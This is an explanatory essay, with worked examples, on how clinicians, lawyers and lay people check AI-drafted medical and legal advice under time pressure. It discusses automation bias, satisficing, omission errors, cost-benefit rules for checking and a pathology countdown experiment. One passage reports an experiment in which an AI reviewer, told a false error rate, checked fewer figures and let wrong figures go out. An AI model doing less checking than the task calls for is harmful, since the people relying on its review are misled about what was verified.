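# How people verify AI-generated medical and legal advice under time pressure

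## What it means to check AI advice, and where time runs short

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what plausibly comes next. Doctors use them to draft replies to patients, lawyers use them to draft court papers, and members of the public ask them about symptoms, leases and court dates. The text usually reads well even when it is wrong, so someone has to check it before anyone acts on it, and they may not have enough time to do so.

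A doctor might open her inbox between two appointments and find twenty messages from patients. In the arrangement that *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes, a model has already drafted a reply to each, using the message and a summary of the patient's record. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* prints a real draft of this type, for a patient whose knee has improved but whose elbow hurts. The draft proposes discussing an x-ray or physical therapy at the next appointment and mentions that no test results are available yet. It is 103 words long, compared with 59 for the physician's own reply.

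Suppose it is half past ten at night and a lawyer has a brief due at midnight. A model wrote the argument that afternoon, citing fourteen earlier cases. Looking up one case, reading the relevant passage and making sure that no later court has overruled it might take ten minutes. Checking all fourteen would then take two hours and twenty minutes, and the lawyer has ninety minutes left.

### Reading, approving and verifying

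The doctor can read a draft and notice whatever looks odd. She can approve it by pressing "send", whether or not she has read it closely. Or she can verify it by comparing it with something independent, such as a source, the patient's record or a judgement she had already formed herself. For the patient with the sore elbow, she would verify the draft by opening the test results to see whether there really are none. Reading and approving are forms of review, and even a careful review can leave every factual statement unverified.

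The difference is hard to see from the outside. The elbow draft closes with a notice that software generated part of the message and that a named person reviewed and edited it. A patient who receives such a notice can't tell whether that person opened the results. Researchers sometimes blur the distinction too. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, reports a mean "verification rate" of 70% for AI-drafted text and describes the rest as text that entered the drafting process without line-by-line review. By that definition, a clinician could verify all of the text without opening the patient's record.

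Human review catches many errors but takes time. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half for twenty drafts.

Verification is only as reliable as the reference used for comparison. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

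### Four kinds of error

Some errors in AI advice are easier to check than others. The easiest is what lawyers call a hallucinated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist or does not match its name. One search in a legal database will usually expose it. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which sorts AI uses by how easily people can detect their errors, however, calls fake citations in legal motions difficult to detect. Both views make sense, because a fake citation has a plausible name, court and year, so a reader sees nothing wrong with it unless they look it up, which reveals the problem within a minute.

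Errors are harder to find when the source is real but the text misstates it. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists will be falsely reassured. She also has to open it and compare what the court held with what the brief attributes to it. The medical equivalent is a note that differs from what someone said in the room. In one of the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited, a tentative remark about a small contusion had become a definite diagnosis.

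Even that comparison does not reveal a wrong judgement based on correct facts. A draft reply might list a patient's drugs and kidney results accurately but recommend a dose too high for those kidneys, or a brief might quote three cases word for word but apply the wrong legal test to them. Looking up the facts would not expose either error, because every item that one could look up is right. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) hypothesises that checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. If so, checking takes up the time that the model saved in drafting.

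The last kind of error is an omission, such as a reply that leaves out a warning about a drug interaction or a brief that leaves out the one decision that goes against the client. Because the missing material isn't on the page, the checker must already know what belongs there or work it out from the record. Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

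The best measurements of how hard omissions are to find come from tests of AI systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower, where chance would give 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Asking more insistently whether anything was missing did not help much. It did help to have the system first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission.

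It is less certain whether people show the same gap. Drawing on simulation studies, *For the record* reports that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify, since they have to recognise what is absent. Fox and colleagues made no comparison with human reviewers, but they suspect that the gap may be peculiar to machines and that people miss omissions about as often as other errors. The order given here therefore rests on reasoning, and experiments on people could still change it.

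### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice in place of one's own search for evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. It produces two sorts of mistake by the person using the system. In a commission error the person follows advice that is wrong. In an omission error the person misses something because the system did not mention it. (An omission is a gap in the advice. An omission error is the human failure that may follow from it.)

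A small study that Sánchez reviews shows how omission errors can occur. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined the same images from 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so these rates do not represent an ordinary clinic.

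Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Engineers who study automation call these misuse and disuse, as in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Automation bias is one of several causes of overreliance. For example, a lawyer may make an honest effort to verify a citation but misread the case and accept the error. Underreliance is also a problem when time is short. A doctor who distrusts every draft and writes twenty replies from scratch spends time replacing sound text, which leaves less time for the draft that was wrong.

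### Four forms of time pressure

Time pressure here means having less time than a full check takes. It has at least four forms, which leave the checker with different choices.

| Form | Medical example | Legal example | What the checker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | An experiment with 60 seconds per case | A timed exercise for law students | How to use the seconds |
| Deadline | A discharge letter due before the patient leaves | A brief due at midnight | When to start, how much to include, whether to ask for more time |
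| Workload | Twenty drafts between appointments | One legal-aid lawyer with forty open files | How to divide time among items |
| Urgent case | A suspected stroke | An application to stop tomorrow's eviction | Whether to act first and check afterwards |

Countdowns suit laboratory experiments because the experimenter can set them exactly, but they remove options that people use at work. A lawyer with ninety minutes left can cut five citations and verify the remaining nine, while a participant with 60 seconds on the screen can only go faster. Under a deadline, however, every delay in drafting leaves less time for verification, which can't start until there is a draft.

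Workload doesn't limit the time available for any single item. The doctor could spend half an hour on the elbow, but she would have less time for the other nineteen patients. The pressure also lasts for months, long enough for habits to form, and Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads. An hour-long experiment with rested volunteers will show little of these effects.

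In an urgent case, delay does harm, so a shorter check may be the right decision. In one stroke trial in Sánchez's review, automated detection of blocked arteries, combined with group messaging, led to clot removal starting about 11 minutes sooner. A doctor who acts on such an alert before checking everything has not necessarily been careless, though doing the same with a routine message about an elbow would be harder to defend.

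The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people over-rely on automation, particularly under time pressure or high workload. The warning is fair as a general statement, but a hospital cannot use it to judge whether a result from a 60-second countdown will hold for a doctor with a full inbox. People under all four pressures probably stop checking once the text seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. What counts as good enough, and what people give up by checking further, will differ from one pressure to another.

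### Who answers for the advice

In a clinic, the clinician is responsible for checking AI advice. AHRQ describes the provider's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, with the clinician as the "final filter". Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor in a patient's care.

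In court, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, no matter who or what drafted it. Doctors and lawyers have training, access to medical records or case law, and licences they could lose. A tenant who asks a chatbot how long she has to respond to an eviction notice may have none of these. She is the only person who checks the answer, and she bears the loss if it is wrong. She may not know which independent source to compare it with, so she might not be able to check it properly even with unlimited time.

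### Older models and rarer errors

Most published studies of this subject used models at least one generation older than those of late 2026. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients from 2023 to 2025, and the live pilots among them often used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Error rates from that period are dated. Findings about how people check AI output may stay relevant longer, because human attention does not change with each new release. Errors have also not disappeared. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 audit in which researchers tested three commercial note-writing products on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure.

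Better models make errors rarer, but people are worse at noticing things that seldom occur, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained professionals are susceptible too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among those affected.

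The searchers miss more targets because they demand more evidence, not because they see less well. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, how much evidence the person wants before answering "present". Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of targets found, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard-deviation units. Suppose a searcher's misses rise from 7% to 30% while her false alarms fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Her sensitivity stays at about 3.1, but her criterion rises from about 0.1 to 1.0, which means she wants far more evidence before answering "present".

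Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this pattern. The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Doctors and lawyers seldom get such prompt feedback on the drafts they approve, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. Time limits made no reliable difference, but the tightly timed tasks may have been simpler in other ways.

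Those studies concern rare targets, whereas *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested rare AI errors. Volunteers searched images for a letter T among similar shapes, while a simulated AI system drew a box around whatever it had supposedly identified as the T. In an experiment with 208 people, the system was right on between 50% and 95% of images, depending on the group. Sometimes it boxed the wrong letter, which volunteers could see just by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone caught these errors when the system was often wrong. Significantly more of them got through in the 95% group, although each person there saw only two. Volunteers found it much harder when the system failed to mark the T. They got fewer than 70% of those images right in every group, and did worse than people who had searched without any AI.

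A follow-up with 587 people found the same downward trend as accuracy rose, but this time it was not statistically significant. The direct evidence is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from a task using letters on a cloudy background, which is very different from checking a paragraph of legal argument.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but this doesn't make a more accurate model a worse choice. Matzen and colleagues' volunteers got more images right overall as the system improved. If a model errs in 10 of 100 drafts and the checker misses 40% of the errors, four get through. If it errs in only one draft and the checker's miss rate rises to 70%, an average of 0.7 errors get through. The risk is in relying on the checker to catch a rare error as reliably as she caught errors when they were common. Adding a second checker may help less than expected. *Managing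 Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label images of blood cells, points out that when several people work through the same run of mostly negative cases, their mistakes can become correlated. Two colleagues who have each approved hundreds of sound drafts may therefore overlook the same bad one.

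## Satisficing as an account of when people stop checking

Economists in the early 1950s usually assumed that people knew all their options, could put a value on every outcome and picked the best. In 1955 Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that nobody had evidence of people doing such calculations in choices of any complexity. He described a simpler procedure that someone with limited time and knowledge could follow.

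One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, a term from psychology. To find the price with the highest expected return, the seller would need to know the probability of every offer on every future day. Instead, he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Chess players also take the first satisfactory option, since a player who finds a forced checkmate rarely looks for another. Simon could cut the lines of play he had to examine in two chess positions from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100 by searching for a good move instead of the best one.

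Simon named this procedure satisficing in a companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He imagined a simple creature that sees only a short way ahead and heads for the first food it notices. Its survival depends on how plentiful food is and how long it can go without eating. Miłkowski points out in *Models of Environment* (2016) that the structure of the environment was one of the most important parts of Simon's theory. For someone checking AI advice, the environment includes how often the drafts are wrong and how visible the errors are.

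Satisficing theory describes a person considering a series of offers, so it has to be adapted for a lawyer with a single AI draft. She can treat the draft as the offer and ask whether it is good enough to file. She then looks for signs of quality one at a time, such as fluent prose, a familiar case name or a citation that turns up in a database, and stops when she is satisfied. How much she has verified depends on which sign satisfies her, and if she stops at fluent prose, she has verified nothing.

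People often stop checking early. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often users of several chatbots looked at the sources beside an answer. ChatGPT's users looked most often, but they hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. This is consistent with satisficing on plausibility, although some users may already have known the answer.

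### What a run of correct answers does

Simon suggested, as "a vague principle", that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. By this principle, a lawyer whose software keeps producing good drafts should come to expect better ones. People who write about AI often assume the opposite, that a run of correct answers makes users less demanding.

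A user has two standards: how good a draft must be, and how much evidence she wants before she believes it is that good. Reliable software can raise the first and lower the second, so she may expect better drafts but check them less. Simon added that people may consider fewer alternatives when good ones come easily. This is closer to reduced checking, but he was writing about options rather than evidence.

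*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner 2026) gives a formula for how a user updates her estimate of a system's reliability. She starts with a stated reliability ρ₀ and then sees n answers, of which m prove correct. Her new estimate is (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n), where κ is the number of observed answers that the stated reliability counts for. If she is told that the system is right 90% of the time, and κ is 10, then after 20 correct answers in a row her estimate is 29/30, so her expected error rate has dropped from 10% to about 3%. In Trattner's model, she then becomes less likely to check, even though the system may not have improved. If it errs 10% of the time, about one user in eight will see 20 correct answers in a row by luck.

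Trattner has not yet tested the model on data. The model also assumes that the user learns after every answer whether it was right, but a lawyer at work usually doesn't. An error she doesn't check looks the same to her as a correct answer, so she is likely to count it as a success, and the software will seem more reliable the less she checks.

Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, calls this kind of decline "verification drift". In the LSJ article *The siren's song of GenAI*, he describes assignments by 28 law students whom he had trained to check AI output. Few of the assignments cited invented sources, but several cited real sources for claims that do not appear in them. He suggests, only as a possible explanation, that the students began cautiously and came to trust the polished text. The finished assignments can't confirm this, because a student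 who checked very little from the start would have handed in much the same work.

### When a check is worth making

A person who did want to calculate could use a simple rule. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > w × t

where p is the chance that the error is there, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss if it gets through, w the value of a minute and t the number of minutes the check takes. The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what it costs. When the time is fixed and too short for everything, the checker should rank the possible checks by p × d × L / t, the loss prevented per minute, and work down the list.

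The rule also explains why some checks are useless no matter how much time people have. If a brief leaves out a decision, rereading the brief has a d close to zero. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work that the AI was meant to save.

In this invented example, a brief cites 20 cases and the lawyer has 60 minutes left. Losses are measured in arbitrary points, and citing a case that does not exist counts as 100.

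| Check on one citation | p | d | L | t (minutes) | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 2% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Is the quotation accurate? | 4% | 1 | 20 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Did the court hold what the brief claims? | 8% | 0.9 | 60 | 12 | 4.32 | 0.36 |

If a minute of her time is worth 0.2 points, all three checks pass the test, and with a free afternoon she should make them for every citation, which would take 320 minutes. If she has only 60 minutes, she should first confirm that all 20 cases exist (20 minutes), then read three cases for their holdings (36 minutes) and check one quotation (3 minutes), for a total of 59 minutes.

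This plan reduces the average number of errors in the brief from 2.8 to about 2.1. The expected loss falls by a larger proportion, from 152 points to about 98, because the plan covers the errors that carry the largest losses. Nearly two thirds of the expected loss remains, even though she has used the hour as well as anyone could.

A satisficer calculates none of this. She might spend five minutes looking up the first five cases, find them all and decide that the citations are sound. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 cases was fake was 33% before she started, and there is still a 26% chance that at least one of the remaining 15 is. If software that invents one case tends to invent several, finding five real ones lowers the remaining risk further. She still hasn't checked whether the quotations and holdings are accurate.

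Another satisficer might make sure that each citation is entirely right before moving on to the next. By the end of the hour she has finished three citations and part of a fourth, and she has not looked up the other 16 cases. Because she worked in this order, she has prevented less than half as much loss as the best plan would have.

### Calculated effort and simple rules

Some cognitive scientists think people come closer to optimizing than Simon supposed. In their view, known as resource rationality, the mind makes roughly the best use of its limited time and mental effort, so what looks like carelessness may be a sensible way to save both.

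Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what an optimal checker would do if the chance of finding an error grew with the time spent looking. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability q, and that an error takes κ minutes to find on average. After V minutes of searching, the chance that an error is there but still hidden is q × e^(−V/κ). Each further minute finds a hidden error with a probability of about 1/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the time the error would cost later and R the time needed to repair it now. The checker should go on until another minute of searching saves only a minute, which happens at

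V = κ × ln[q(c − R)/κ].

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. It is then worth spending about 12 minutes checking each draft from a model that errs in 10% of drafts, and less than a minute if the model errs in 1%. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time. Until the error rate falls that far, a better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce errors in the finished documents, because the checker cuts back enough to offset the improvement.

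An optimal checker still could not justify stopping after a short run of good drafts. She would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find them all correct to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. After twenty correct drafts, she could rule out only error rates above about 14% with the same confidence.

Simon anticipated this sort of model. He wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if people knew the cost of searching and the value of what they might find, but that they generally know neither. Lawyers are now in this position. Williams notes that a lawyer deciding what to check has no evidence of where a particular tool tends to fail on a particular task. Without p, she can apply the rule only by guessing.

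Deciding what to check also takes time. In an experiment reported in *U-Lens* (2026), participants could make only five checks on a long AI answer. One participant said it was impossible to pick five candidates "by intuition". Participants finished in 22 minutes on average with an interface that helped them choose what to check, compared with 29 minutes with only confidence cues.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer shares Simon's doubts about calculation but argues that a simple rule that ignores most of the available information can do as well as an elaborate method, or better, if it suits its environment. This is most likely when there is too little data to estimate the probabilities well. One of his best-known examples, take-the-best, compares two options on the most informative clue and moves to the next clue only if they tie.

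A lawyer could adopt a similar rule without estimating any probabilities: look up every case first, then read the ones her argument most depends on. In the invented example, looking up all 20 cases takes a third of the hour and prevents about three quarters of the loss that the best plan would prevent. But the rule suits only software that sometimes invents cases. If the software draws on a legal database and invents only one case in a thousand, looking up a citation prevents just 0.1 points of loss per minute, and she would do better to start by reading. A lawyer who learned the rule on one product might not notice that it had stopped working after she switched to another.

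### Telling a reasonable shortcut from a bias

An error that gets through does not prove that the checker was biased. Even the best plan for the 20 citations leaves about two errors in the brief. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that AI advice can lower the quality of a person's final decision even when she makes the best choice about how much more information to gather. She gathers less because the advice already gives her some information, and the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses.

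Skipping a check is reasonable if the effort of checking outweighs its expected benefit, or if the same minutes would do more good elsewhere. It is a mistake if the person skips the check because she misjudges how often the software errs. It looks like automation bias in the strict sense if she keeps accepting the advice unchecked even though she knows the error rate, has a strong reason to care and could check easily.

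The best-known evidence that people weigh effort against benefits comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 people had to identify which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI suggested an exit without explaining it, people overrelied on it more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily trace the path themselves.

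Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. This made no reliable difference in small or medium mazes, but in large ones it reduced overreliance, since following a highlighted line was much easier than solving the maze. A route written in words ("left, up, right") was harder to follow, and people who got it overrelied more than those who saw the line. In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

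Vasconcelos and colleagues then had 114 people each solve some large mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer and others for $0.50. People overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was higher. The researchers conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of human thinking.

Their results suggest that overreliance is not a fixed reflex. They do not show that people check the right amount, because a person can check more for a higher bonus and still check far too little. They also do not rule out satisficing, since someone who wants 50 cents may raise her aspiration level. Mazes also differ from most legal arguments and diagnoses, because a maze has one correct exit that anyone can confirm by tracing a path.

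Field data are harder to interpret. Lijo discusses an experiment in which management consultants used AI for a task that the researchers had chosen to be beyond it. Those consultants finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or cared too little about an experimental task to check the answer thoroughly. To find out which, Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling people how often the model is wrong on that task.

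If the consultants had trusted the model too much but were otherwise careful, telling them the true error rate should make them check more. If they were saving effort on something unimportant, raising the stakes should make them check more. Someone with a strong automation bias would change little in response to either. To identify a satisficer, an experimenter could also vary where the error appears in a list of citations. A person who stops once the first few citations look right will catch a fake if it is second in the list but miss it if it is eighteenth, whereas someone who looks up every case will catch it in any position.

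Lijo tried the false-belief test on AI reviewers, which checked nine figures per brief against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when it had the true rate, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. A wrong belief about the error rate can therefore be enough to produce fast and faulty work in an AI reviewer, but we can't tell from this experiment how people would react.

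Both satisficers and optimisers would check less under time pressure, so a drop in checking alone does not show which explanation is right. Programmers interviewed for *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) liked to review AI code in small pieces but stopped when rushed during a hackathon, a short programming contest. A satisficer would stop because her aspiration level had fallen, and an optimiser because each minute had become more valuable.

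It also matters whose loss L measures. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a rational worker who balances success against her own effort, while her institution judges her on the outcome. A doctor who skips a check saves herself a minute, but the patient bears most of any resulting harm, so her choice can make sense for her and still be wrong for the patient.

Penalties can narrow that gap by making the checker suffer for the error too, but they don't always get people to check. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because court sanctions are worse than the effort of checking. This is too optimistic as a general statement, since Williams cites a database with more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal matters. Some of the people responsible may have thought a sanction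 too unlikely to worry about, and others probably never weighed the risk.

### The verification-value paradox

The time needed for checking also raises the question of whether AI saves time at all. A respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, makes a similar argument about legal practice, defining the net value of AI as the time and money it saves minus the time and money needed to verify its output. Because lawyers owe the court honesty and accuracy, Yuvaraj expects any gain in efficiency to increase the need for manual verification correspondingly, often leaving negligible net value.

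Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the point with a model that does ten hours of legal research almost instantly and produces 25 citations. The article estimates that confirming every case exists and supports the argument could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation, close to the 16 in the invented example above.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply on the Canadian legal website Slaw, rejects the idea. It objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take with and without AI. It also notes that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues and expert witnesses, so checking is not new work. It adds that even a mediocre first draft saves time, and that a firm can use AI only for the parts of a case where it helps.

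The complaint about data is fair, and Yuvaraj himself calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*. The reply has no timings of its own to contradict the paradox. Alimardani, who spent several hours per student assignment comparing claims with sources, thinks AI plus exhaustive checking may take longer than ordinary research for certain tasks. But he was checking other people's work, which is probably slower than checking one's own.

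The two sides disagree partly because they count different hours as verification. In another invented example, a legal memo takes three hours of searching, four of reading cases and three of writing. With AI, the lawyer spends half an hour on instructions and one hour on editing, and still spends four hours reading the cases, as she would have anyway. The total is five and a half hours instead of ten, so Slaw is right that checking need not cancel out the time AI saves.

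Now suppose the lawyer can't rely on the model to have found all the important cases. She has to repeat the three-hour search, so she saves only an hour and a half. If some of the cited cases are wrong and she needs another hour and a half to replace them and repair the argument, she saves no time. Yuvaraj is right whenever the extra checking and repair take as long as the drafting and searching that AI saved. This is most likely in core legal research, where omissions matter and the lawyer doesn't already know the cases. It is least likely when she knows the subject well or the stakes are low, as with a summary for her own use.

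Software that checks citations might change when lawyers stop checking, but so far it helps least with misrepresented content, which takes them longest to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested such systems on 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. Misrepresented content was the hardest kind of error for every system.

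Whether better models will resolve the paradox depends on how lawyers decide what to check. Under the cost-benefit rule, a lower p justifies less checking, so the net value of AI should rise. Yuvaraj replies in effect that L also changes, rising because mistakes harm clients more as people come to trust AI more. For the savings to disappear, L would have to grow about as fast as p falls, and he offers no evidence that it does. His argument is stronger if lawyers have to verify everything regardless of the error rate, because checking then takes the same time however good the model becomes, which limits what AI can save.

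GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on realistic professional tasks, provides figures for such a limit outside the courtroom. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that in OpenAI's own paper, the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Even if GPT-5 had made no mistakes, the time spent on review would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. A newer model can get closer to that limit, but exceeding it would require faster review.

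## Experiments that limit the time to decide

If people stop checking once an answer seems good enough, less time should make them accept AI advice more readily. Few experiments have tested this by limiting medical professionals' time, and the most informative one used images instead of text.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist looks at a stained slice of it and estimates what percentage of the cells are tumour cells. If the share is too low, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

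*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 people who work with such samples, 25 of them pathologists, made this estimate for 20 images. They first worked alone, then two weeks later saw the same images with an AI system's estimate. In each round, ten images had a 10-second countdown and ten had no time limit. The AI system was a real image-recognition model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

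The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 32%, the AI suggests 12%, and she settles on 22%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. That isn't necessarily a mistake. If the advice is as accurate as her own estimate and independent of it, splitting the difference is sensible. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

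The weight can fall below 0 if someone moves away from the advice, or exceed 1 if she overshoots it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

In the example this also gives 0.5, but it doesn't account for the direction of the change. If the pathologist had moved away from the AI, to 42%, her score would be 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it, to 27%.

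Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the data further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and obtained 0.48 and 0.54 after leaving out estimates for which the formula would divide by zero. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) also reports 0.49 and 0.55, but evidently from the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication. Participants' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

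### How often people are misled, and how badly

In a negative consultation, someone changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. This threshold is the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

By this definition, 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI were negative consultations, or about 7%. They were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 each. In another 29 cases, correct advice reversed an initial mistake. Harmful reversals could outnumber helpful ones even though the AI reduced the average error, because the average also includes improvements that don't cross the threshold.

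The average error in negative consultations was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The countdown apparently made these consultations no more frequent but made the errors in them larger. Suppose the true share in the earlier example is 36%. The pathologist's first estimate of 32% is on the correct side of the threshold, and the AI's 12% is on the wrong side. Her consultation counts as negative whether she settles on 22%, which is wrong by 14 points, or hurries and settles on 14%, which is wrong by 22.

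Whether the size or the frequency of errors matters more depends on the decision. Both final estimates would lead to the same mistake about direct DNA sequencing, but other tests have different thresholds, and the larger error could lead to mistakes about more of them. The size of an error in a drug dose can also matter a great deal. Hallucinated citations don't vary in size this way, so the important measure is how often people miss them.

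Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the increase from 19.4 to 27.8 was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations, treating the 38 cases as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −4 to 21 points, so the countdown may not have affected the size of these errors. The errors were equally common with and without the countdown, but a similar calculation suggests that it could have raised or lowered their rate by about four percentage points. A rise from 7% to 11% would matter in a clinic.

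### What the pathology experiment leaves open

No group made the estimates twice without AI. People rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart, and some estimates would have moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one even without AI. The experiment counted these changes as negative consultations whenever the AI was also wrong. Suppose the AI was wrong and the pathologist initially right in 100 of the estimates made under the countdown, and that 8% of such estimates would change sides on a second look without AI. Then eight of the 19 negative consultations would have happened without the AI.

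The missing comparison also makes the rise in reliance harder to interpret. The countdown made people's first, unaided estimates slightly less accurate. A less accurate first estimate tends to be further from the final one, which can raise the reliance score even if the person gives the AI no extra weight.

In their later analysis, Rosbach and colleagues used regression to estimate how much the pathologist's final estimate depended on her first estimate and on the AI's. The coefficients were 0.57 for her first estimate and 0.41 for the AI's without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. But she and the AI assessed the same image, so her final estimate would partly agree with the AI's even if she ignored it. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than her first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would also appear without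 advice, because a second look tends to correct a bad first estimate.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. This may protect them from bad advice, but it could also lead them to reject good advice.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a pathologist's time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. The participants were also unpaid volunteers with no clinical information about the patients, and may have taken less care than they would at work.

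### Lay people solving puzzles against the clock

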